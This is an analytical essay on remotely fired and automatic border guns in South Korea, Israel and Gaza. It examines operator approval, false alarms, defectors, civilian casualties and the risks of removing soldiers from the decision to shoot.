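Velez-Green concedes that the sensors cannot distinguish fighters from other people. He proposes that an operator be able to switch the gun off, either by sending a signal or with a switch on the gun. He accepts that the gun might shoot some people by mistake before the operator stops it, but he expects this safeguard to prevent a massacre. Yet his case for automatic fire assumes that the operator has too many guns and targets to approve each shot, and such an operator would also struggle to notice one gun firing at people with their hands up. The switch on the gun would be of little help in a battle because somebody would have to go out to it.

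Secrecy is another difficulty. An automatic mode can deter North Korea only if North Korea believes it exists, but Velez-Green himself thinks that South Korea could not admit to having one. Rumours might provide some deterrence, but a state that denies having a weapon loses much of the weapon's value as a threat.

He also gives little weight to accidents. If a gun killed a North Korean soldier who had strayed or was defecting, the soldiers on the other side might shoot back, and their commanders would not know whether anyone in Seoul had meant to start a fight. An automatic gun could make a planned war less likely but an accidental one more likely, and nobody has the data to say which effect would be larger.

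Velez-Green limits his proposal. He thinks an automatic gun would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross are not a military threat. He also worries that states could call a weapon defensive and then use it to attack. He therefore wants defensive robots fixed in place, with a range too short to reach far into a neighbour's territory, and wants states to agree on how to check each other's weapons.

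The ethicist George Lucas, in the Tribune-Review, makes a different case for a robot sentry. He argues that a machine doesn't have to protect itself from injury, so it can take more time over its warnings and may shoot the wrong person less often than a frightened soldier would. This is a good reason to move the soldier away from the fence but a weaker one to remove him from the decision, because a soldier in a distant bunker is also safe and can also wait. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects automatic fire even if the machine identifies its target correctly. He argues that killing a lawful enemy may still be inappropriate in some situations, and that the ability to classify people doesn't settle when it is.

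### The Super aEgis II and its cautious buyers

DoDAAM's gun is bigger than Samsung's. It weighs about 200 kilograms, according to StrategyPage (2011), depending on whether it carries a 12.7 mm machine gun or a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. The turret can turn a full circle. DoDAAM claims that it can detect a person at three kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. Sources agree more closely on these figures than on those for the SGR-A1.

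SIPRI reports that the Super aEgis II can also sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and that DoDAAM was working on software to recognise friends and enemies by their uniforms. Otherwise its sensors rely mainly on heat and movement, so they cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier. Recognising uniforms would not solve this completely, because a soldier who surrenders is still in uniform.

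DoDAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to detect people, question and warn them through a speech interface, and fire if its program called for it, all without a human operator. It is the clearest example of a border gun that its manufacturer presented as fully automatic. The spoken warning gave people a chance to turn back, but the gun's program determined what counted as obeying.

Prospective buyers worried that the Super aEgis II would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM revised it to run with a human in the loop, with a human on the loop or with nobody supervising. With a human in the loop, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. (On the SGR-A1, the password was something the intruder had to know.) DoDAAM said that all its customers had chosen the human-in-the-loop mode.

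The customers' caution makes sense given where they put the guns. SIPRI says that buyers Qatar and the United Arab Emirates use the gun to protect air bases and important infrastructure. The people most likely to walk past it are the owner's soldiers, mechanics and contractors. A commander at an air base cannot presume that everyone in view is an enemy, and would immediately be held responsible if the gun killed one of the base's workers.

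These facts come largely from DoDAAM, which had an obvious interest in presenting its customers as responsible. SIPRI took them from a 2015 BBC article by the journalist Simon Parkin. The automatic modes also remained in the product. The password would stop a careless or angry soldier from firing, but not a government that had decided to use those modes.

According to SIPRI, some lawyers consider the unsupervised mode always unlawful, because the gun cannot recognise civilians or judge whether the harm to them would be excessive. Others think it could be lawful where nobody expects civilians and the circumstances justify force, and give the DMZ as an example. The second view has some merit for a strip that really is empty, but it does not account for enemy soldiers who come to surrender.

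### What became of the two guns

In 2010 the South Korean army planned to finish the SGR-A1 trial by the end of the year and then put the guns at guard posts along the whole border. It's unclear how much of this plan the army carried out. In 2013 Samsung was still talking about plans to deploy them, and Kang would not say how the army was using them. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several were reportedly in operation. Two years later SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as retired, without giving a reason.

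The South Korean army probably tested the SGR-A1 inside the DMZ in 2010. Agence France-Presse placed the trial at a guard post in the central section of the zone, and Army Technology placed it on the zone's southern side. SIPRI says that neither South Korean gun ever stood in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. The armistice is weak evidence against the two reports, since both Koreas kept armed guard posts in the zone for decades. SIPRI may well be right that the army never adopted the SGR-A1 permanently, and it also says the army tried out the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq. StrategyPage reported in 2011 that South Korea was installing the Super aEgis II "along the DMZ", which could also mean just south of it.

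Samsung sold Techwin to the Hanwha group in 2015. At an arms fair in Seoul that October, the renamed company was promoting two unmanned ground vehicles for work on the border, according to Shephard Media's *Unmanned tech to patrol DMZ*. The Super aEgis II lasted longer than the SGR-A1, and SIPRI still listed it as in use in 2017. South Korea kept looking for ways to keep its soldiers off the front line, but a remotely fired gun at one of its guard posts failed in 2020 when soldiers tried to use it.

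## South Korea's plan for guard posts without resident soldiers

At 7:41 a.m. on 3 May 2020, four heavy machine-gun bullets hit a South Korean guard post in the DMZ near Cheorwon. They came from a North Korean post across the Military Demarcation Line, the border that runs through the middle of the zone. Yang, a defence reporter for the Asia Business Daily, later compiled a timeline from military officials. The soldiers were at their battle positions within four minutes, and the deputy commander found three bullet marks at 7:51. At 7:56 the battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered them to return fire.

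The post commander first tried a K-6, a 12.7 mm machine gun that soldiers could fire from a control room without exposing themselves. It failed because its firing pin, the metal rod that strikes the cartridge, had broken, and three attempts at emergency repairs between 8:01 and 8:04 did not help. The soldiers moved a K-3 light machine gun into place and fired 15 rounds at 8:13, which was 32 minutes after the first impact. Five minutes later the division commander ordered another 15 rounds from a K-6 fired by hand. A second report, Yang's *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*, puts the order to use the K-3 at 8:03, so the order may have come ten minutes before the shots.

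StrategyPage (2020) identified the failed weapon as a Super aEgis II and guessed that its sensors might not have detected anyone. The broken firing pin rules out that explanation. The weapon could have been a Super aEgis II, which can carry a 12.7 mm machine gun, but StrategyPage cites no source for this, and Yang's military sources mentioned only a K-6 on a remote firing system.

The broken pin delayed the soldiers by about 12 minutes. They and their commanders spent the other 20 working out what had happened and deciding what to do, which may have been useful. South Korean officers came to believe that the North Koreans had fired by accident, partly because the North Koreans were changing shifts and walking around without helmets. The United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice, could not determine whether the shots were deliberate, but found that both sides had violated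 it. A gun that returned fire automatically would have fired before anyone could consider whether the shots were accidental. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, warns that faster decisions leave the two Koreas less time to communicate before fighting starts.

Remote guns can also be fired by accident. Stars and Stripes (2025), an American military newspaper, reports that a South Korean soldier did this in January 2023, firing four rounds near the border from a KR-6, the remotely operated version of the K-6.

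In 2020 the soldiers could switch to another gun because they lived at the post. South Korea now plans to rebuild some of its guard posts without resident soldiers.

### Fewer guards and more cameras

South Korea guards the border with guard posts inside the DMZ and, behind them, a chain of general outposts where soldiers watch a long fence. Most of the planned cuts concern the general outposts. English-language reports often call both "guard posts".

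On 7 April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said he would reduce the frontline guards from about 22,000 to 6,000. Yun reported in the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo that the other soldiers would move to bases in the rear and come forward in an emergency. The army would also defend a wider area with the help of AI surveillance instead of concentrating on the fence. Ahn soon had to calm fears that the guards were about to leave. TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage* quotes a Facebook post in which he gave 2040 as the target date and promised to proceed in phases.

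The main reason for the plan is that South Korea has fewer and fewer young men. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the active-duty force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, and that the number of men eligible for conscription could drop to 100,000 a year by 2045. Ahn called it "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with troops. Lengthening military service could slow the decline but not reverse it.

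Combat brigades now take turns guarding the border fence, which interrupts their training. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports that, as a first step, dedicated security groups will take over from them in the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions from 1 October 2027. If these groups work well, the army will create larger security brigades at corps level. According to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*, the army also intends to finish modernising the border's surveillance equipment by 2028 and to have an AI system for managing border operations by 2033.

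The 22nd Division already uses AI to analyse camera images. The ministry chose the division for a trial in 2021, after its soldiers were slow to catch a North Korean who had crossed the border that February. The division's commander lost his job over the failure. DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) reports that the contractor, S1, finished upgrading the division's cameras and control systems in December 2024. The upgrade was meant to reduce false alarms and improve visibility at night and in bad weather.

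The history of these systems justifies some scepticism. S1 also helped build the border's first electronic surveillance system in the 2000s. Yang writes in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that the companies' equipment failed the army's tests, and the army then relaxed its requirements. When the army promoted the AI trial in 2021, a military official told Yang that no local officer understood what the new equipment was or how it worked. An operator who doesn't know how the software picks out a person will struggle to tell when it is wrong.

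Other critics doubt that the plan can work. The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reports that the military thinks it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI software, and has around 500. It has no room for many more, and security rules prevent it from renting computing capacity from commercial cloud companies. The shortage seriously hinders the ministry's wider plans for AI, but it need not stop the border project, because recognising people in camera images takes much less computing.

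The newspaper columnist Koo (2026), in *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, accepts that more automatic surveillance may be unavoidable but thinks the government is moving too fast. He points out that Israel relied on a sensor-lined fence around Gaza and moved many guards elsewhere before Hamas attacked in 2023. North Korea's army is much stronger than Hamas, so Koo wants the guards to stay until the cameras are better and routes are prepared for bringing troops forward. His argument for the routes is the strongest, because detecting an attack helps little if the soldiers in the rear arrive too late.

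### The rebuilt guard posts

Under a 2018 military agreement, South Korea demolished 11 of its roughly 60 guard posts in the DMZ, and North Korea withdrew from 11 of its own. The agreement later collapsed. North Korea sent troops and heavy weapons back to its posts, and South Korea built temporary replacements in 2025. The Asia Business Daily reports that permanent ones will follow, starting with a 14.4 billion won post in the army's 5th Corps sector that should be ready in 2029.

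Soldiers will not live at the post in peacetime and will come only for operations. A tower will carry radar that can detect movement behind foliage, medium-range cameras, and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses to record an object's shape. These sensors will run day and night. If they detect enemy movement, the post is to respond with remote weapon stations armed with 12.7 mm machine guns and 40 mm grenade launchers. In an emergency, reconnaissance drones will take off from a bunker with an opening roof.

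Mines are another reason to keep soldiers out of the zone. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three soldiers near the demarcation line. Bahk (2026) reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* that the army's chief of staff, General Kim Gyu-ha, then told the American commander in Korea that robots and drones should go in instead. Kim admitted that the technology still had gaps and that a machine might stray across the line and cause an incident. A fixed gun would not stray, but it could still fire across the line.

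It is unclear who would authorise a shot from an empty post. The best guide is the rules the Joint Chiefs of Staff described after the 2020 exchange. A battalion commander orders the use of heavy weapons such as the K-6, but the commander of a guard post may act first if he has to. An empty post has no commander, so the decision would fall to the battalion commander, or to an officer in a distant control room if the army authorises one. Either would depend on what the sensors transmitted. In 2020 the soldiers felt the bullets strike, judged which North Korean post had fired, and picked up a piece of ammunition that revealed the calibre. A remote operator would have had little of this evidence.

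None of the announced plans includes guns that fire by themselves. In a 2022 road map, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense placed AI border surveillance in the first of three stages, in which machines only recognise things. The last stage, from 2028, is called "full autonomy" and covers machines that also make decisions, but the ministry's examples are command systems, including one that helps commanders decide. Still, the rebuilt posts will contain nearly everything an automatic gun needs, and a remote operator's approval could become a formality.

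When North Korean soldiers cross the line, South Korean troops now broadcast a warning and then fire warning shots. In October 2025 they fired warning shots at about 20 North Koreans who had come about 800 metres south of the line, according to Oh (오), in *중부전선 화천서 북한군 1명 야간 귀순*. North Korean soldiers have been laying mines and building fences along the border, so a group that crosses may be a lost work party. StrategyPage writes that people usually identify themselves or turn back when warned.

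An operator could carry out both steps remotely, with a loudspeaker and a burst over people's heads. But a 12.7 mm gun is a frightening way to give a warning, and a grenade launcher is hardly suitable. The operator has no lighter weapon and cannot walk out to meet someone who obeys.

### False alarms

Sensors on the fence raise an alarm when a person or animal touches, climbs or cuts it, but birds and strong wind also set them off. Yang reports that when the Joint Chiefs studied the system from February to June 2020, each company outpost had a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average. That is about 320 a day, enough to take up all of a guard's time if he treated each one as real.

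The Joint Chiefs had a reason to make the old system look bad because they wanted to justify buying a new one. But other figures also suggest that it was unreliable. The army recorded 2,749 malfunctions and errors in the five years to August 2020, or about 1.5 a day. Heavy rain that month damaged the network, and Yang's *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored* reports that 15.9 kilometres were still out of order in November. The alarms could locate an intrusion only to within about 30 metres on the eastern front and 50 metres further west.

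Comparable figures for the new AI system don't seem to be public. Image analysis should be good at ruling out birds and moving branches, which would save the guards a great deal of work. Fog, rain and snow will still make the camera images less clear.

Fewer false alarms would also do little to show that an automatic gun was safe. If a camera detects a defector and the software labels him a person, the alarm is correct, but the gun could still wrongly treat him as an attacker.

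### What defectors did and what the guards noticed

In 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the DMZ undetected and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. South Koreans still call it the "knock defection", and an opinion article in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun cites it as evidence that the army needs more automatic sensors inside the DMZ. The failure to detect him was embarrassing but did him no harm, and better sensors connected to an automatic gun might have killed him. If guard posts had no resident soldiers, he would also have needed to find one with someone inside to accept his surrender.

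In November 2020, another North Korean climbed over the border fence, and the surveillance system again did not work properly. The guards have done better in several recent cases.

In August 2024 a North Korean staff sergeant walked across the eastern end of the border and said that he wanted to defect. In the next case that the army made public, on 3 July 2025, South Korean soldiers detected an unarmed man near the demarcation line and tracked him. A team then approached, identified themselves as South Korean troops and led him to safety before they knew what he wanted. The next day, the Joint Chiefs still did not say whether he was defecting, according to MPR News (2025).

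On 19 October 2025 an unarmed North Korean soldier crossed the central part of the border. The Joint Chiefs described the response as a "standard guidance operation", in which the army identified, tracked and monitored him before taking him into custody. So the men who crossed survived because of an established procedure rather than the kindness of particular guards.

The best-documented recent case happened at about 10 p.m. on 23 June 2026. Yun (2026), in *North Korean soldier defects across Cheorwon border*, reports that thermal observation devices helped the army track a soldier, probably in his early twenties, and guide him across. He was unarmed. NewsTomato's *북한군 1명, 철원 MDL 넘어 '귀순'* (2026) adds that the army confirmed his wish to defect after taking him into custody. He may have been working on North Korea's new border defences and slipped away.

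None of the published accounts mentions raised hands or a white flag. The men seem to have told soldiers what they wanted, in at least one case only after the soldiers had reached them. Until then, the guards knew little except that a man was walking south alone and, at some point, that he carried no visible weapon. A commando could have looked much the same, and a thermal camera might not show a pistol under a coat.

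An automatic gun could have wrongly fired on these men. If it was set to treat everyone who crossed the line as hostile, it would have fired on all of them. If it was set to spare only people with raised hands, it might have fired on a man who was willing to surrender but had not yet seen anyone to surrender to. A gun that broadcast a warning first would have been safer, provided that the man understood the warning. "Stop or turn back" is a reasonable order to a lost work party, but a defector who obeys by turning back returns to the army he has just deserted.

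Guards who walk up to an unknown man at night may be attacked or step on a mine. A loudspeaker could do part of their job by telling him that he has reached South Korean troops and where to wait, but someone would still have to search him and bring him in.

These successes also don't show how often the system misses people. The army announces only the crossings it detects and those in which the person turns up afterwards, so its record leaves out infiltrators who come and go unseen.

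### People coming from the south

Some people who approach the border are heading north. At about 3 a.m. on 17 March 2026, a soldier watching a thermal camera near Paju noticed a man in his fifties close to a fence in the restricted area south of the DMZ. The army followed him on camera and sent several teams, which arrested him as he tried to get past the fence by the Imjin River and handed him over to the police, all within an hour, according to Oh in *새벽 3시 민통선 철책 침투 시도*.

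In October, a woman in her thirties cut the main border fence near Cheorwon in several places and tampered with its sensors, using metal tools she had brought. On 26 November the army found another woman, a North Korean defector, walking towards the fence about 200 metres from it. Police questioned her about possible espionage, as Kim reports in *N. Korean defector in custody after unauthorized entry into restricted front-line border*.

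Software that classified people only by their behaviour could reasonably have classified the first woman as a saboteur, because she cut the fence and disabled its sensors. Even if she was one, the soldiers could arrest her. The second woman had passed through a village of about 500 people inside the restricted area. Its residents need permits but live there legally, so an army that moved its guns back from the DMZ to the fence could no longer presume that everyone nearby was an enemy.

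Each of these arrests required soldiers who could reach the person in time. The cuts will leave fewer soldiers at the front, so anyone who obeys a loudspeaker order may have to wait longer in front of the gun for soldiers to arrive.

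## Israel's remotely fired guns at the Gaza fence and in the West Bank

Israel put guns on the fence around the Gaza Strip partly so that its soldiers would not have to go out to meet people there, as South Korean soldiers do with most of the people they catch at their border. After Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, army patrols along the fence still faced snipers, bombs and kidnappers. The state-owned arms company Rafael developed a remote weapon station for this border and sells it as Sentry Tech. The Israeli army calls it Roeh-Yoreh ("sees-fires") and has used it since about 2008. English-language reports also call it See-Shoot, Spot and Shoot, or Spot and Strike.

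### The towers and their sensors

StrategyPage (2010) describes unmanned armoured towers about 15 feet (4.6 metres) tall and six feet (1.8 metres) across. A cover on top hides the machine gun until an operator opens it. Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010), based on a visit to the operators' training course, gives the calibre as half an inch (12.7 mm). Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives it as 7.62 mm, and the army may have used both. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*, a 12.7 mm gun can typically control ground to a depth of 1 to 1.5 kilometres.

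A camera beside the gun works at night and can zoom in. Fibre-optic cables carry the picture to a control room a few kilometres away. *Robotic Guns* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a description according to which the guns also receive targeting information from ground sensors and from manned and unmanned aircraft. The cameras are useless in fog, so the soldiers switch to radar.

Accounts differ on how far apart the towers were. Haaretz reported one every few kilometres, while the journalist Cook reported one every few hundred metres in *Israel’s Video Game Killing Technology*. One of the four forward control rooms, at Yiftach, had five guns in 2023. If the others had as many, about 20 guns covered a border of 60 kilometres, or one every three kilometres. That fits Haaretz's account, and guns with a range of 1.5 kilometres would just about cover the border at that spacing.

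### What Israel announced in 2007

The first reports made the system sound more automatic than it was. Opall-Rome (2007), in *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*, wrote that the army was creating "automated kill zones", but also that someone had to verify and authorise each target before an operator pushed a button. Egozi, in *Automated border*, announced the world's first automated border and its "robotic snipers", but they too had human operators. "Automated" seems to have meant mainly that the sensors and guns shared one network. Before the army withdrew from Gaza, Gabi Ashkenazi, who became chief of staff in 2007, explained that it would lose depth and would make up for this with the time gained from instant pictures.

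Defense Industry Daily noted that a human still had to activate and fire the gun "for now". People involved in the project also talked about eventually closing the loop between sensor and shooter, which could mean that software would fire the gun or only that data would travel faster. In later detailed accounts of the towers, a soldier always fires the gun.

In 2021 the army also began patrolling the Gaza fence with the Jaguar, a six-wheeled robot that carries a machine gun. Roblin (2021), in *After Its Gaza War, Israel Is Sending Armed Robots to Watch Hamas*, mentions a reported mode in which the robot can fire by itself as programmed. There is no good evidence that the army has used this mode.

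### From first sighting to shot

The lookouts who watch the fence are young women doing their military service. Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) describes six of them, aged 18 and 19, in front of black-and-white screens at the Kissufim base. A raised seat in the middle of the room was reserved for the gun's operator. By 2016, each lookout at the Nahal Oz base had three screens, each showing five views, according to NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video*. When someone came too close to the fence, she marked the spot with a red diamond, which set off a siren in the room.

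According to Haaretz's report on the training course, the lookout first had to judge from a person's gait and what he was carrying whether he might be an attacker. The army called this "incriminating" him. Her shift commander then examined the screen. If she thought the matter was serious, she passed it to the battalion's operations room next door. The battalion commander or his deputy decided whether to accept the identification and whether to open fire, often after looking at the screen himself.

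A lookout with the extra training took the raised seat only at that point. An officer in the operations room controlled one of the gun's two safety catches, so the lookout could not fire alone. She released the other catch, aimed with a joystick and pressed a button.

This is a strong form of keeping a human in the loop, because the second catch is built into the weapon and doesn't depend only on a standing order. The army said the whole procedure took less than two minutes. A person walking towards the fence covers about 150 metres in that time, so the commander often has time to try something milder first, such as having the cover opened to show the gun or ordering a shot near the person to scare them away.

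The procedure still depends heavily on the first identification. Everyone sees much the same picture, and the officers hear the lookout's interpretation early. Major Uri Avital of the Field Intelligence Corps called the lookout "the professional, the authority" on what the person was and what he held, although the commander decided whether to shoot. Bar Keren, a 20-year-old operator, stressed that the commander decided and she could only make recommendations. Each could sincerely regard the other's part as decisive. If the lookout mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, further approvals will correct the mistake only if somebody looks again and is willing to disagree.

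### Documented shootings

The army must know roughly how many people the guns have hit, since every shot needs approval, but it refused to tell Haaretz. The newspaper wrote in July 2010 that operators had apparently shot "several dozens" of people, whom it called terrorists, in two years. Cook wrote later that month that Israeli media believed the guns had killed several dozen people, which is a stronger claim than Haaretz's because some of those shot may have survived.

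Cook also reports that the army admitted using the system to kill at least two Palestinians in December 2009. They were several hundred metres inside Gaza. The army was then enforcing an unmarked buffer zone up to 300 metres deep, so they may have been near its edge or outside it.

Casualty figures for the whole fence don't distinguish the remote guns from soldiers' rifles. Human Rights Watch, using United Nations figures, reported that Israeli forces killed four civilians and wounded more than 60 near the fence in about the first two months of 2014. There were no reports of Israeli forces shooting armed fighters there that year. The civilians killed included a student on a picnic and a woman with an intellectual disability who had lost her way. Having several people approve a shot gives little protection if the orders allow fire at people like these. Israel's Supreme Court considered the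 legality of such orders in 2018.

### The operators and their work

In 2010 this was the only weapon in the Israeli army that women alone operated. Haaretz attributed this to manpower considerations: the army gave the job to women who already worked as lookouts. Avital said the army chose only those with at least a year's experience of the Gaza border. Shlomo Brom, a retired general whom Cook quotes, gave another reason, which was that women could do the job without breaking the social taboo against risking their lives.

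The course lasted a week and included two days on stress and fear with an organisational consultant. The army later decided to follow up with mental-health officers. Keren told Haaretz that being the one to shoot was "very alluring", but that it was also hard to pick up something like a PlayStation joystick and kill. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 of a "PlayStation mentality to killing".

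Colonel Tal Braun, who ran the training school, said he didn't want the soldiers to feel that way, and that no graduate had failed to shoot when the task required it. The army meant this to reassure people about its training, but it would be more reassuring to know how often an operator had questioned a target and what happened when she did.

The soldiers in that report spoke to a newspaper that the army had given rare access. Haaretz separately reported complaints from lookouts about lack of sleep, food shortages and harsh, arbitrary punishments. One former lookout described several suicide attempts at her base within a short time. These complaints concern lookouts in general, but the gun operators came from among them.

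*Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024), an oral history based on dozens of interviews, found that lookouts also had little influence. A former lookout who had become an officer said she could advise and argue for a course of action, but the decision was never hers. Before October 2023, lookouts reported unusual activity in Gaza, and the army did not take some of their warnings seriously. According to a press investigation cited in the oral history, a senior commander told one soldier to stop raising the alarm or face a reprimand or punishment. Officers who dismiss a lookout's warnings may also dismiss her doubts about a target.

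### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas drones disabled the gun towers early in the attack of 7 October 2023. The drones were sold online for as little as $6,500, while the border fence had cost about $1 billion, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Middle East Institute says drones reportedly dropped explosives on some of the guns and on the generators of communications towers.

A few guns still worked for a time. Shir Eilat, an officer at Nahal Oz, shot attackers with one until it stopped working, according to a lookout whom Rotlevy and colleagues interviewed. Eilat was among the soldiers who died. Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* reports that the lookout Isabella Sanger arrived at Yiftach as a reinforcement and heard that all five guns were down. She tested them anyway and found one that worked. After getting clearance, she fired at fighters who had tried to escape in a stolen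 army vehicle and then fled on foot. She missed at first, waited until they came into the open, and killed them.

There seems to be no public figure for how many soldiers the towers replaced. Opall-Rome wrote that the system removed the need to send infantry to intercept intruders, which gave the army a reason to keep fewer soldiers near the fence. Roblin reports that the Jaguar robots, a different machine, were supposed to reduce the guarding force by one battalion, which shows that the army hoped technology would let it station fewer soldiers there.

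The guns were only one reason so few soldiers were ready. The army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, later said their intelligence had relied on technology at the expense of people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. Rotlevy and colleagues add that, despite unusual activity in Gaza in the hours before the attack, the army did not raise the alert level in the sector and sent only a very small reinforcement. If commanders had expected a large attack, they could have brought in more soldiers while keeping the towers.

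But relying on the towers made that misjudgement more damaging. The army's cameras, guns and communications all depended on exposed equipment along the border, so a single wave of cheap drones could leave it unable to see the fence, use much of its firepower there or call for help. Patrols can fail too, but destroying a generator would not disable all of them at once.

If the drones had only cut the link to the control room, a gun with its own sensors and power could have kept firing without an operator, but not if a drone had wrecked its camera or barrel.

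The attack also showed that the operators were less safe than the army had assumed. Their control rooms were in bases near the fence, and Hamas attacked all of them. Fire destroyed the control room at Nahal Oz, and most of the women who served there were killed or taken hostage.

### The turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub

In 2022 the army installed a different remotely fired weapon at two places in the West Bank. Its soldiers there police a civilian population under occupation, so the law-enforcement rules matter more than they would against an attacking army. The Los Angeles Times article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* describes twin turrets on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp and others in the city of Hebron. The Al-Aroub turrets, built by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said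 it was testing them only with such "nonlethal" ammunition.

A soldier inside a guard tower selects the target and the ammunition. The software tracks the person, can lock on to a particular part of the body, and releases the shot only after calculating factors such as wind, distance and speed. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, said that a "man in the loop" always decided who was a legitimate target. The soldier does make that decision, but the software partly determines when the gun fires. Between the decision and the shot, the person may raise his hands, or a child may step in front of him, so the soldier has to keep watching and be able to cancel the shot.

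The army argued that better aim would reduce injuries, because soldiers could avoid bystanders and the more sensitive parts of the body. Residents of Al-Aroub complained that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Both may be right, because accurate aim can protect someone from a badly placed sponge bullet but does little to protect neighbours from gas that spreads. One shopkeeper said that people kept their doors and windows shut, and raising their hands would not have protected them from the gas.

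ZNetwork reports that some Palestinians have lost eyes to sponge bullets and others have died. Issa Amro, an activist who passed the Hebron turret every day, feared both malfunctions and deliberate misuse. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former US Army sniper, thought that such systems could reduce violence because they aim better and feel no emotion. But he expected that armies would eventually equip them to kill without international norms to prevent it.

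### The plan to bring Roeh-Yoreh to the West Bank

In 2024, Israeli Army Radio reported that the army planned to install dozens of Roeh-Yoreh guns in the West Bank. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, the guns would stand at the entrances to Israeli settlements and at other control points, and a reconnaissance unit of the West Bank division would operate them. Manufacturing had already begun.

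In 2007 a senior Israeli official defended the Gaza towers by arguing that nobody had any business approaching the fence. That argument does not apply to a settlement entrance or a checkpoint in the West Bank. People approach these places every day to get home or to work, so their presence is almost no evidence of their intentions. An operator would have to pick out an attacker among them, perhaps within seconds, and a heavy machine gun is poorly suited to shooting at one person in a queue.

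A soldier standing at the entrance can ask a driver to stop and show his papers. If the army uses the gun to replace such soldiers rather than back them up, the operator may have only the driver's movements to judge by.

### Guns inside Gaza since the ceasefire

The ceasefire of October 2025 left Israeli troops in more than half of Gaza, behind a boundary known as the yellow line. According to the Associated Press's *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (2026), the army has built more than 23 kilometres of earth barrier near the line. The army also confirmed that it has set up a "security zone" with intelligence and technological assets. These could include remotely fired guns, but they could equally be cameras and radar.

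The National's *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza* (2026) reports that Gaza's Hamas-run government media office counted 23 cranes with machine guns and surveillance equipment east of the line. *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026), a statement by the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, gives the same number of sites and adds that soldiers operate some of the guns remotely. Kobi Michael, an Israeli researcher, told The National that the army needed height to see over the ruins and stop Hamas from rearming.

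Some remotely fired guns are therefore probably in use along the line, although their number is uncertain. At least one post still has a machine gun fired by hand. In Ynet's *From rubble to trenches*, a reservist sits behind a firing slit and holds the gun.

Particular deaths are harder to connect to the cranes. On 13 June 2026 a bullet fatally wounded Khalil al-Masri, a man in his early forties, at a café in central Gaza City. Local investigators told his family that the shot had most likely come from a crane east of the city, because no drones were overhead and they found no gunfire nearby. PCHR says only that the fire reportedly came from the direction of army positions and cranes. The two accounts also disagree about whether the bullet hit his chest or his head. The army did not comment. In another case, UNICEF's *Geneva Palais Briefing* states more firmly that a crane-mounted gun shot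 a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent.

The café was far from the cranes. A heavy machine-gun bullet can kill well beyond the distance at which a gunner can reliably hit one person, so whoever fired may have been aiming at someone else. Mahmoud Ayyad, who lives in the same part of the city, told The National that his family had stopped using two east-facing rooms. That is a sensible precaution, because behaving peacefully does not protect a person from stray bullets.

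Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, warned in October 2025 that anyone who approached the ceasefire line "must know they may be hit", according to L'Orient Today's *'It gets closer every day'*. By August 2026 troops apparently had stricter orders about when they could fire. In Ynet's *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line*, a commander complained that his troops could no longer fire beyond the line, even at men they took for Hamas members. If such orders also cover the guns on cranes, those guns are now much less dangerous to people on the other side, although those people cannot tell that the orders have changed.

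### What a person on camera can do

A person near the Gaza fence might not know the gun is there until its cover opens. Avital said that Palestinians had learned what to expect next. That may be true of local farmers, but a child or someone who is lost may not know that the movement is a warning, or which way to go to be safe.

The operator probably cannot hear him. The towers have audio sensors, but Cook and Haaretz mention them only as letting the operator hear the gun firing. A microphone that picks up a heavy machine gun beside it may not pick up a man shouting from 300 metres away. Haaretz describes the tower and the warnings in some detail but does not mention a loudspeaker. The army could have fitted one, since the Jaguar has a public-address system and Egozi's article describes unmanned patrol vehicles at the same border with voice communication equipment.

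A person can still respond with gestures and movement. Turning round and walking away with empty hands is probably the safest response, because the lookouts judge people by their gait and by what they carry. But a farmer who puts down a tool near the fence could look like someone planting a bomb, and a person running away in fear could look like an escaping attacker.

Surrender is harder because the gun is there to stop people from approaching the fence, and a person may walk towards it to give himself up. He would have to stop, raise his hands and wait for soldiers to fetch him, although the army bought the system partly to avoid sending soldiers out. In clear weather the operator should be able to see his hands. In fog, radar may show where he is but not whether his hands are raised.

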